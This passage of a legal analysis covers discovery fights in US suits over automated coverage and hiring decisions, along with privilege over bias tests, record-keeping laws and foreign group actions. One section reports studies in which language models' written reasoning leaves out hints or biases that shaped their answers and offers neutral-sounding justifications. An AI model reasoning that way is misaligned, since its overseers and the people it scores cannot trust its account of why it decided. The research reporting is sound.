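| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold | Elkins's reason |
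|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Papers on how it handles nursing-home claims, and all its documents analysing nH Predict | Papers on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, and on compliance with general medical standards | A witness swore that NaviHealth doesn't use the program in those hospitals, and the patients had no evidence against this. The request about medical standards was too broad. |
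| Development of nH Predict | Papers on how it works, its goals and its expected benefits, and the developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it | Whether the company designed it to replace physicians matters to the contract claims. She was "not persuaded" that the rest does. |
| Purchase of NaviHealth | Papers on buying it to handle post-acute claims, and on the savings expected there | General figures on value, revenue and profit | Projected savings on these claims are relevant. Total earnings don't help to measure contract damages. |
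| Investigations | Papers on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Papers on internal investigations of other algorithms | Those government investigations concern the same conduct. A heavily regulated insurer faces many others that don't. |
| Staff evaluation and discipline | Records for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Other employees' disciplinary records | These employees' work is directly at issue. Opening everyone's files would need a compelling reason. |
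| AI Review Board | Members' names, and papers on its oversight of nH Predict | Nothing | The company's own review of the program is directly relevant. |
| People behind the denials | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 proposed class members, and names of those who trained staff on nH Predict | Names of the staff involved for the rest of the class | A list covering only the named plaintiffs was too short, but a full one would include thousands of employees. |

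Elkins also let the patients obtain documents on policies and training dating back to January 2017, although UnitedHealth said it did not use nH Predict until July 2019. Documents from before and after that date should show what changed when the program was introduced. She cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled, and the patients say it rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is weaker evidence against the program than it looks, because the Senate investigators counted requests for advance approval, and UnitedHealth maintains that it uses nH Predict only after a patient has entered a nursing home. If that is true, something else probably caused most of the increase, such as an instruction to reviewers to be stricter, and the patients may find evidence of it in the older documents.

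The ruling on rehabilitation hospitals hurts patients such as William Hull, whose claim concerns UnitedHealth's refusal to approve a rehabilitation hospital stay in advance. He must now prove, without seeing the company's documents on decisions of that kind, that software affected the refusal. As in the Cigna case, the company's sworn statement was enough to defeat an allegation that the patients could not yet support.

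The projected savings could be strong evidence of what UnitedHealth wanted from NaviHealth, but an insurer may also hope to save money by ending stays that patients don't need. The patients would have a better argument if the projection assumed a fixed cut in days with no medical reason.

Plaintiffs also have to ask for things by the right name. The patients requested papers from UnitedHealth's "Responsible AI Board", and the company first replied that no such board existed. It later acknowledged an "Artificial Intelligence Review Board". The patients also say that UnitedHealth first named four people who had trained medical directors, then six, and confirmed two more only after the patients had found them independently. Plaintiffs who don't know how the company is organised can easily accept an incomplete answer, whether or not it meant to hide anything.

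The names and addresses are useful because lawyers can generally speak to a company's former employees without its permission. A former NaviHealth care coordinator could explain what happened when someone kept a patient in care beyond the forecast date, and could tell the lawyers which reports to request.

### Workday and its customers' data

UnitedHealth makes its own coverage decisions and has the records of them. Workday stores job applications for thousands of employers, and on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday did not have to produce those applications.

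A party must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract gives each customer "all right, title and interest" in its own data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contract also allows Workday to disclose the data under a court order, and the plaintiffs argued that this gave Workday control of it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Judge Beeler rejected the argument because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand.

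The result seems odd, since a court order was what the contract required, but federal courts in the western states define control as a legal right to get the documents. Courts in New York also ask whether a company has the practical ability to get them, so a similar request might succeed there.

The ruling leaves the disparate-impact analysis without much of the data it needs, because the people who joined the suit can't supply records of the applicants who passed. To get those records, the plaintiffs need *subpoenas* (formal demands for evidence from people outside the case), possibly one for each employer.

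Workday gave the plaintiffs a customer list on October 7, 2025. By mid-January, the plaintiffs had not sent a single subpoena for evidence that their lawyers had repeatedly called central to keeping the age collective together, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). They also appeared to have left entire sets of Workday's documents undownloaded for several months.

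Once the plaintiffs sent subpoenas, some employers told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work it out. If an employer still refuses, the plaintiffs normally have to ask a court near that employer to enforce the subpoena, so a few dozen refusals could lead to hearings all over the country.

Incomplete replies would weaken the statistics. In the earlier hiring example, the gap between older and younger applicants was about 4.7 standard errors. If only a fifth of the applicants' records arrived, the same gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance. Employers with the worst results have the most reason to resist, so the records that arrive may understate the gap. But Beeler reminded the parties that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", as CDF Labor Law notes.

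The plaintiffs may also have been wrong to give up applicants' names. They asked Workday for the names but told employers in the subpoenas that they didn't need them, so Beeler treated the request as moot. Researchers often estimate race from surnames and addresses. First names give some indication of sex and age, so they might have partly made up for the ages that Workday says are missing from the data.

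Workday's own bias tests might have helped the plaintiffs, but Beeler held them privileged. She did order the company to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count its staff by job type, race and sex, and its workforce reports for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors' employment practices. She found these reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities because the company uses the same AI tools that it sells.

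Workday's EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for its customers' data, because they don't cover age or rejected applicants and Workday is only one of the many employers that use its software. Plaintiffs also don't have to prove knowledge in a disparate-impact case, though proving it could support extra damages for a wilful violation. In June, Judge Lin struck the theory about Workday's own hiring, which removed the most direct use for the reports.

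A suit against the vendor covers people who applied to many employers, but the employers hold their records. A suit against one large employer would cover fewer people but give the plaintiffs a much better chance of obtaining complete data.

### The cost of two million pages

Cigna produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California suit over PxDx. At one page a minute, a single reader would need 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, to read them all once. At $60 an hour, that review would cost $2.1 million.

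The lawyers agreed to use *technology-assisted review*, in which people mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses those choices to sort the rest, so nobody has to read them all.

Questioning witnesses also takes time. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) describes a request for Cigna to answer on 23 topics through *corporate representatives*, witnesses whom a company prepares to speak on its behalf. Cigna chose two representatives to cover both the California suit and *Snyder*, the parallel Connecticut suit. The plaintiffs also asked to question ten individuals. Cigna's remaining representative could not testify until October 13 to 15, after the September deadline, so the two sides asked to move that deadline and most of the later dates. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

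A judge would probably find most of this work disproportionate to one patient's claim for a few hundred dollars. The work is easier to justify for a proposed class, but its cost also adds to the pressure on an innocent insurer to settle.

The volume of documents is a poor measure of what the patients have learned. One table listing every claim that PxDx flagged, the doctor who signed the denial and how many seconds the doctor spent on it could be more useful to them than a million pages of email.

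### Samples and deleted logs

The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York set useful precedents for collecting a program's outputs. News publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how the program had used their articles, but OpenAI routinely deleted some conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise delete. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

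The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations out of tens of billions. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Conversations that didn't reproduce any articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

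People suing over automated decisions need a sample of scores that includes people whom the software treated well. If an employer deletes scores after a few months, the plaintiffs must ask it to preserve them before then.

The sample could be much smaller than OpenAI's. With a random sample of 1,000 denials, an expert could usually estimate the share that matched nH Predict's forecast to within about three percentage points, whether the insurer had issued 100,000 denials or ten million. With a random sample of 300, the number of class members in Elkins's order, the estimate would usually be within about six points. Her order gives the patients the names of the staff involved in those cases, but they would still need the forecasts.

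### Trade secrets, protective orders and sealing

Vendors often object that their software is a trade secret. US law doesn't give trade secrets absolute protection from discovery, and Rule 26 lets a judge set conditions for seeing them. The judge usually does this in a *protective order*, which limits who may read confidential documents and forbids using them outside the case. The order may let an expert read source code on a computer with no internet connection and print only a few pages. Elkins denied the request for the nH Predict code because she didn't think it was relevant, so she didn't have to decide whether these precautions would have been enough.

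A protective order makes it easier for plaintiffs to get evidence but limits who else can see it. The public has no general right to read what the parties exchange in discovery, but it can normally read documents filed with the court unless the judge finds a reason to seal them. Many courts require a stronger reason to seal a document that bears on the outcome of the case than one that concerns only a discovery dispute.

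Patients' privacy can keep evidence secret too. UnitedHealth filed a two-page "Medical Director Review Form" about the care of Frank Perry, whose estate is one of the plaintiffs. In the *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), both sides asked the court to keep the whole form sealed because it contains his health information. They had good reason to protect his medical details, but a redacted copy might have shown what UnitedHealth asks its physicians to consider, which is close to the central question in the case.

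In the Workday case, the company objected that letting applicants choose from a list of its customers would be "unfairly prejudicial" to those customers, according to HR Dive. The judge instead let Workday give the outside administrator the names of customers that had turned on its AI features, so a rejected applicant can't simply look up whether an employer used them.

The public has learned some facts from arguments over evidence. The dispute over UnitedHealth's documents revealed that the company had an AI Review Board and 130 current medical directors, and the Workday plaintiffs quoted testimony about application numbers when they asked for a class. But if these cases settle before trial, much of what the lawyers have read may stay secret. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents, so people who later sue another insurer over the same program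 may have to start discovery again.

### What an expert could test with the model

With a working copy of the software and suitable records, an expert could run several tests that documents alone don't allow:

- **Repeat an old decision.** The expert enters the original facts into the version in use at the time. If the result differs from the one on file, someone may have changed the inputs or the software.
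- **Change one fact.** Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports. The expert could substitute a similar college, leave everything else alone and compare the scores. Doing this with thousands of résumés would show whether the effect is consistent.
- **Try another design.** The expert could remove a factor and see whether the model predicts equally well with a smaller gap between groups. Plaintiffs can sometimes win a disparate-impact case by showing that the employer refused such an alternative.

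An expert would also want to know which point in the range of likely stays nH Predict forecasts. If it gives the median stay of similar patients, about half of them will need longer even if the program is working perfectly. If it gives a date by which only 30% are ready to leave, about 70% will need longer. An insurer that routinely stopped paying on that date could be acting in bad faith even if a physician signed every denial.

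The data behind the forecast could be misleading too. Some of the six million patients in NaviHealth's database may have gone home because their insurer stopped paying, not because they had recovered. A program trained on those shortened stays would underestimate how much care later patients need. This is the best argument against Elkins's refusal to order production of the data and rules. The documents she did order on how nH Predict works may help show whether the data is misleading, but they are unlikely to show why each past patient left.

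Her decision is easier to defend on the promise that physicians would make the decisions, because running nH Predict again can't show whether a physician exercised independent judgement. Similarly, a change in Mobley's score wouldn't prove that a recruiter saw the original one. Evidence of what people did has to come from records of their work and from testimony. Training slides that call a forecast "a guide" don't prove that staff felt free to ignore it. NaviHealth's target of staying within 1% of projected days is better evidence of the pressure on staff, but the lawyers still need the individual files to identify the patients who lost coverage as a result.

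## Whether the threat of suit makes firms document how decisions are made

Plaintiffs can obtain a record only if the firm made and kept it. The suits so far give firms reasons to keep more records and reasons to keep fewer. Cigna got three plaintiffs' claims dismissed because it could show that its PxDx software had not handled them. But NaviHealth's written target of staying within 1% of projected days is some of the best evidence against UnitedHealth.

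The records a firm needs depend on the defence it would make. An insurer accused of letting software replace its doctors would want to show when a doctor opened each file, what the doctor read and how often doctors departed from the software's forecast. An employer whose hiring tool passes fewer older applicants would want a *validation study*, which compares people's scores with how well they later do the job. Either kind of evidence would be much more convincing if the firm had produced it before anyone sued.

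An employer may also need records to justify fixing a problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because almost no Black firefighters had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. An employer has more freedom to redesign a tool before anyone applies, but it needs more than a statistical disparity between groups to discard results afterwards.

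Keeping records is also risky for a firm, because they can prove what it knew. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer that knowingly or recklessly breaks the law can owe double back pay. An engineer's email warning that a tool marks down older applicants would be very useful to a company that acted on it, but if the company did nothing, the email could become evidence for doubling the back pay.

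### A firm deciding whether to test

Suppose a vendor has sold a hiring tool for a year and is deciding whether to test it for bias. All the figures are invented:

- The test costs $200,000 and has a 25% chance of finding bias.
- Fixing the bias would cost $1 million.
- Leaving it in place would cost an expected $3 million in future lawsuits.
- If plaintiffs obtained results showing bias, the vendor's expected liability to people it has already scored would rise by $2 million.

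The vendor's other liability for the past is the same whether or not it tests, so the comparison can leave it out. The expected costs are:

without a test: 25% × $3 million = $750,000

with a test: $200,000 + 25% × ($1 million + added liability if the results come out)

| Legal position | Cost without a test | Cost with a test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results stay privileged. | $750,000 | $450,000 | Test |
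| Plaintiffs get the results. | $750,000 | $950,000 | Don't test |
| Plaintiffs get the results, but a clean result would save the vendor $400,000 in defence costs. | $750,000 | $650,000 | Test |
| Plaintiffs get the results, but courts hold a missing test against the vendor, which adds $300,000 to the cost of not testing. | $1,050,000 | $950,000 | Test |
| Plaintiffs get the results, but the vendor must also keep all scores and applicant data. | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Test |

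The last row assumes that plaintiffs with the raw data could find the bias themselves. Not testing would then protect the vendor less, so the expected cost of leaving the bias in place rises to $4 million. Plaintiffs would also learn less from the vendor's own results, so those results add only $1 million.

With these numbers, and ignoring any savings from a clean result, the vendor would test as long as it thought the chance of disclosure was below 60%, so it doesn't need to be sure that privilege will hold. Privilege also lets it see the results before deciding whether to disclose them. It could use a clean result in its defence and keep a bad one private, although a judge might order it to hand over related tests if it did.

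The table assumes that the vendor fixes any bias it finds. Suppose it tests and learns that the fix would cost $4 million instead of $1 million. If the results are privileged, it will save money by leaving the bias in place and accepting the $3 million risk. If plaintiffs could see the results, and knowingly leaving the bias in place added $2 million in damages, doing nothing would cost $5 million, so the vendor would pay for the fix. Disclosure therefore makes firms less willing to test for bias but more willing to fix it once they find it.

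### Workday's privileged bias tests

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* wanted the data, code and results from Workday's own bias tests. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that all three were privileged. Maatman and colleagues report that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had "curated" the data, that it ran the tests to get legal advice and not for business purposes, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had also limited access to people who needed the material to give legal advice.

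The plaintiffs argued that test data and code were underlying facts, which the Supreme Court's ruling in *Upjohn* (1981) excludes from the privilege. Beeler answered that lawyers had selected this data, so producing it could "reveal the thought processes of counsel", according to Favro in *AI Governance*. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, explains that she drew on a 2004 decision from Georgia that left raw data open to discovery but protected a lawyer's choices about how to compile and analyse it.

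That distinction matters more because the same order also denied the plaintiffs Workday's customers' application data, so they had neither the company's analysis nor the raw data to run their own tests.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, since mentioning outside the lawsuit that tests exist reveals nothing about their results. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be fair, and Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that does so puts the privilege at risk. The outcome is still uncomfortable for applicants, because Workday can reassure customers by saying that it tests, while the people its software scores can't find out what the tests showed.

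They can't judge the quality of the tests either. In an earlier dispute, the plaintiffs asked for data showing which groups people belonged to in the material Workday used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", according to Beeler's May 2025 discovery order. It may have estimated people's groups in some other way, but nobody can compare how a tool treats older and younger applicants without at least estimating who belongs to each group.

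The plaintiffs asked District Judge Rita Lin to overturn the privilege ruling. Houston Harbaugh reports that on June 24 she called it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The standard is deferential, so she didn't have to decide whether she would have ruled the same way. The decision doesn't bind other judges, and the privilege question could come up again if Workday relies on its tests at trial.

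### Where a lawyer's involvement was not enough

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, OpenAI tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and its models' outputs. Its in-house lawyers had told employees to work together on copyright compliance, and OpenAI argued that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice. In October 2025 the court ruled that it was an ordinary business document. Favro, in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, notes that the spreadsheet contained no comments from the lawyers and no label marking it as privileged. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but that was not enough to make the spreadsheet privileged.

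OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel, at its top lawyer's direction, for discussing legal questions. The court reviewed each disputed message and protected only those that asked for or contained legal advice. A company therefore can't make its engineers' discussions of a scoring model privileged simply by inviting a lawyer to join.

Later rulings in the same litigation concerned OpenAI's deletion in 2022 of two datasets that it had built from pirated books and used to train earlier models. OpenAI first told the plaintiffs that it had deleted them because of "non-use", then claimed that its reasons were privileged. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the privilege over communications about the deletion. District Judge Sidney Stein reversed her in February 2026 because the reference to non-use had not revealed any legal advice (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright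 Infringement Litigation*, Stein, 2026).

Wang had also reasoned that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI was claiming to have acted in good faith, so the plaintiffs could examine what its lawyers had told it. Stein disagreed because plaintiffs have to prove wilfulness, and a defendant can deny it without offering evidence about its beliefs. But if OpenAI called employees to testify that they thought their conduct was lawful, it would lose the privilege. By the same reasoning, an employer could deny knowingly using a biased tool and keep its lawyers' tests secret, but it couldn't then tell a jury that the tests had convinced it the tool was lawful.

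Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of fraud, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff (2026), in the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*, held that these 31 documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms allowed Anthropic to disclose what users typed, and Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Judge Rakoff added that the answer might be different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

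Critics have argued that software like this is a tool and that using it isn't a disclosure to anyone. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff against one such critique. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a case with the opposite result, in which a worker suing without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court called such programs "tools, not persons" and protected her material as *work product*, meaning material prepared for litigation.

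A personnel manager who asks a public chatbot how to justify rejecting an older applicant has probably created evidence for the plaintiffs, but a lawyer who has an expert test the same company's hiring tool in order to give legal advice probably has not.

### Candid testing or hidden results

Defence lawyers see the *Mobley* ruling as a reason to test, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction. A company that fears its results will appear in a complaint may decide not to test, as in the second row of the table, whereas one that can consult its lawyers frankly may find a fault and fix it.

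The same advice can help a company hide bad results. It deals more with who sees the test than with how good the test is or what the company does afterwards. It can also make a fault harder to fix, because the engineers who would have to correct a model may not be among the people who need the results to give legal advice. Lawyers can tell the engineers what to change, but the more widely they explain why, the weaker the claim of confidentiality becomes.

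Congress tried a compromise for lenders in 1996. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, a lender can keep the results of a *self-test* for discrimination from government agencies and rejected applicants, but only if it takes appropriate action to correct likely violations. Under a similar rule, the vendor in the hypothetical example would still have a reason to test, but it could not keep the results secret and leave the bias in place. The lending rule covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. It excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check a scoring model.

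Nobody has measured whether companies test more when the results are privileged, so the case for privilege depends on assuming that they do. Privilege is much easier to defend where plaintiffs can get the raw data, because keeping the lawyers' analysis private then doesn't hide any bias.

### Deleted records and Rule 37(e)

US law generally requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal judge can do if electronic evidence disappears. The judge works through several questions:

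1. Did the company already have a duty to preserve the information when it was lost?
2. Did the company fail to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it elsewhere?
4. If so, did the loss harm the other side's case? The judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
5. Did the company intend to keep the information from the other side? Only then can the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

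Suppose an employer's system deletes hiring scores after 90 days. If it deletes a score before anyone has complained, and nothing else suggests a lawsuit is coming, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. If a rejected applicant's lawyer then writes to the employer about age bias and the deletions continue, the employer has probably failed to take reasonable steps. It could still avoid any penalty if the vendor has a copy. If no copy exists and the employer merely forgot to switch off the deletion, the judge can tell the jury that the scores are missing but can't tell it to assume they showed bias.

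The committee that drafted the rule explained why in a 2015 note, which EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces. Information lost through carelessness, even gross carelessness, might have helped either side. This reasoning is logical, but it helps a company that carelessly destroyed the only scores. The plaintiffs have to prove what the company intended, usually from its own emails.

The rule also lets a company avoid producing evidence by never creating it. A duty to preserve records doesn't oblige an insurer to log how long each doctor spent on a file. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warns that companies can still face broad discovery demands once a case has begun. But an order like the one over OpenAI's chat logs can't recover the details of a decision made two years earlier if nobody logged them.

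### Laws that require records

Since October 1, 2025, California has required employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, even if no one has threatened to sue. J. J. Keller Compliance Network reports that the previous period was two years, and that the rule also covers applications and selection criteria and applies to employers' agents. Its application to agents could matter for vendors, because the plaintiffs in *Mobley* argue that Workday acts as an agent of employers.

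California's AI employment regulation makes bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality of the tests, their results and what the employer did about them. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, overstates the rules by describing them as requiring tests. The regulation is in tension with the *Mobley* ruling, because an employer that wants credit for testing has to show the results and so can't keep the same tests privileged. Houston Harbaugh therefore recommends running tests for legal advice separately from tests for regulators. A company could then show its compliance test to a court and keep a more searching one confidential.

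CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep figures on how its selection process affects different groups, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer a disparity from the missing data. The 1978 federal guidelines behind this warning are narrower. They let enforcement agencies draw that inference if the employer also has unusually few members of the group in the relevant kind of job, and they cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age.

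Breaking a record-keeping law doesn't automatically lead to a penalty under Rule 37(e) either. According to the 2015 note, such laws serve many purposes, so breaking one doesn't prove that a company failed in its duty to the people now suing it. If a California employer deleted its scores after one year, a federal judge would still have to work through the same questions. But the employer would find it harder to argue that its deletion routine was reasonable, and the state could act on the violation itself.

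The European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring, health insurance pricing and public benefits. Vendors and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and vendors must keep technical documents for ten years.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date for these kinds of system as December 2, 2027. (The EU's revised product liability directive separately lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence.)

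Six months is short for a lawsuit, since in most US states a worker has 300 days just to file a discrimination complaint with the federal agency. The EU rule is also vague about what the log must contain. It covers events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't expressly require each person's score or the reason for the decision. A company could keep a compliant log that shows the software was working but not why it ranked a rejected applicant low.

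### What a language model's reasoning can prove

A decision record may contain three kinds of output that are easy to confuse. A *score* is the software's result, such as 2.5 out of 5. A *generated explanation* is text written to account for a result, such as "insufficient management experience". *Written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, is what a language model writes while working towards its answer.

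A stored score is good evidence of what the software produced, especially if the date and model version are recorded with it. The reliability of an explanation depends on how it was produced. Some programs calculate which factors lowered a score, while a language model may simply write a plausible reason after seeing the result. Lenders have to be particularly careful, because federal rules require a refusal letter to give the reasons that actually affected the decision.

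Experiments show that a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer, even though it looks like better evidence because it comes before the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint about the answer and once without. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so length does not show that reasoning is complete.

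In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did badly when tested with hints, so a single "faithfulness" figure from a vendor would mean little unless the reader knew which test produced it.

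The experiment closest to a hiring case is Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models résumés that differed only in names suggesting the applicant's race and sex. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants and women. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and showed no sign of the bias, so an employer that saved all of it would not have found the bias by reading it.

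METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported more encouraging results in August 2025. When a clue was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the model's reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. A model can use a name or graduation year without such work, so bias in hiring is one of the harder things to detect by reading its reasoning. Companies have since replaced the models used in all these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems in use today, but they are a good reason to test a system before trusting its reasoning.

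A log that omits age may be only weak evidence that age didn't influence a rejection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that age influenced any given rejection, and that the model's logged reasoning includes age in 25% of the cases where it mattered and in none of the others. Out of 200 rejections, age would influence 100, and the log would omit it in 75 of those. The log would also omit age in the 100 rejections where it played no part. The chance that age influenced a rejection when the log omits it is therefore 75 out of 175, or 43%, only slightly lower than the initial 50%.

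A log that does mention age is much stronger evidence. If it describes an applicant as "probably close to retirement", plaintiffs can show that the model inferred the applicant's age and noted it. They would still need to show that this changed the result. The log can also prove that the model received a particular document, or that a company instructed it to prefer recent graduates, but not that a recruiter read any of the log.

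Changing the graduation year and running the application again would better test whether age mattered. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the expert would have to repeat this many times, using the exact version that made the decision. If the employer rents the model from another company, the supplier may retire that version within a year or two. Four years of saved reasoning wouldn't solve that problem, but a bias test run while the model was in use might.

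### Whether firms have changed their records

There is very little direct evidence that litigation has made companies keep better records. The Massachusetts settlement required the lender Earnest to test its models and keep the results, but that shows only what one company promised after an investigation. UnitedHealth has an AI Review Board, but that doesn't show that a lawsuit led the company to create it.

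Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking it. Some may also have tested without publishing. The low number fits the second row of the table, in which the prospect of disclosure discourages testing, but weak enforcement could explain it just as well.

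Most of the other evidence is advice from lawyers, which doesn't show whether companies follow it. CDF Labor Law tells employers to test regularly and document it well. Morrison Foerster recommends an inventory of AI tools and plans for suspending automatic deletion when a suit is likely, but it also advises against keeping AI data indefinitely when no law requires it. Favro suggests limiting access to test data to lawyers and the technical experts working for them. A company that followed all of this advice could keep more complete records of scores while allowing fewer people to know what those records show.

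## Group actions in Europe, Britain and Australia

A court in Amsterdam or Sydney, like an American one, needs records to work out what a program did and has to decide whether thousands of people suffered the same wrong. Some of the other obstacles in the American suits exist only because of American law. Companies elsewhere can rarely use an arbitration clause to keep consumers out of court, but people who sue there and lose usually have to pay part of the winner's legal costs.

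| | United States | European Union | England and Wales | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause in a consumer contract | Courts usually enforce it, along with any class waiver. | It usually fails if the company imposed it before the dispute. | It does not bind consumers with claims of up to £5,000. | Courts can strike it out as unfair. |
| Evidence from the defendant | Broad discovery | Much narrower in most countries | Fairly broad | Discovery if the judge orders it |
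| Winner's legal costs | Each side usually pays its own. | The loser pays at least part. | The loser usually pays most. | The loser usually pays most, but ordinary group members pay nothing. |
| Who is in the group | In most suits for money, everyone who doesn't opt out | Each country decides. | Mostly people who sign up | Everyone who doesn't opt out |

In 2023 Australia's highest court refused to enforce a class waiver in a cruise ticket because the term was unfair. American companies sometimes lose such arguments too. *Uber's own fine print sinks its arbitration bid in pricing class action* (Santiago, 2026) describes a recent case that Uber lost because of the wording of its own terms, which the company can rewrite, unlike a law on unfair contracts.

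Australia also has no certification stage. Seven people with related claims and one substantial issue in common can start a class action, and a defendant who wants it stopped has to persuade the judge.

The rule that the loser pays both sides' costs matters most to whoever finances the suit. Suppose a case over a credit score costs each side €2 million, and an outside funder covers the claimants' costs in return for 25% of any compensation. If the claimants lose, the funder pays both sides' costs, a total of €4 million. If they win, the lender reimburses the funder. With a 40% chance of winning, the funder's expected cost is €2.4 million, so it needs a claim worth more than €24 million to expect a profit. If each side paid its own costs, the threshold would be €20 million. With a 70% chance of winning, however, making the loser pay lowers the threshold from €11.4 million to €6.9 million.

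The rule therefore helps strong cases and discourages weak ones, as American critics of class actions would like. But it also discourages people from testing new legal theories, and many claims over automated decisions depend on such theories. Limits on funding can have a bigger effect than the costs rule. Germany caps a funder's share at 10% in suits by consumer associations, and at that rate the weaker case would need €60 million at stake. Ireland largely bans commercial funding.

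### The Representative Actions Directive

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), has required EU countries since June 2023 to let consumer groups sue for both money and court orders. Only a *qualified entity*, a consumer organisation or public body approved by a government, can bring such a suit, so a law firm can't bring one in the name of a borrower it has recruited. To sue in another EU country, an organisation must be non-profit and independent, have been publicly active for at least 12 months, and publish its sources of funding.

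A qualified entity that only wants to stop a practice can sue without signing up consumers or proving that any of them lost money or that the company was careless. An association could therefore challenge a lender's scoring software without finding a rejected applicant, whereas the patients suing Cigna lost three named plaintiffs because the software had not handled those plaintiffs' claims.

Suits for compensation are harder. Each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live outside the country where the case is heard always have to opt in. The organisation that brings the suit may have to pay the winner's costs if it loses, but consumers normally don't. Funders may not influence the case in ways that harm consumers' interests or back a suit against their own competitors, and judges can require disclosure of where the money comes from.

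The directive also protects only consumers, so it covers borrowers, tenants and policyholders but generally not job applicants or workers. It applies only to breaches of the EU laws it lists, which don't include the main discrimination directives. The list does include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act, whose *Article 110* (European Commission, 2024) added it. But most of the AI Act's relevant duties don't apply until December 2027.

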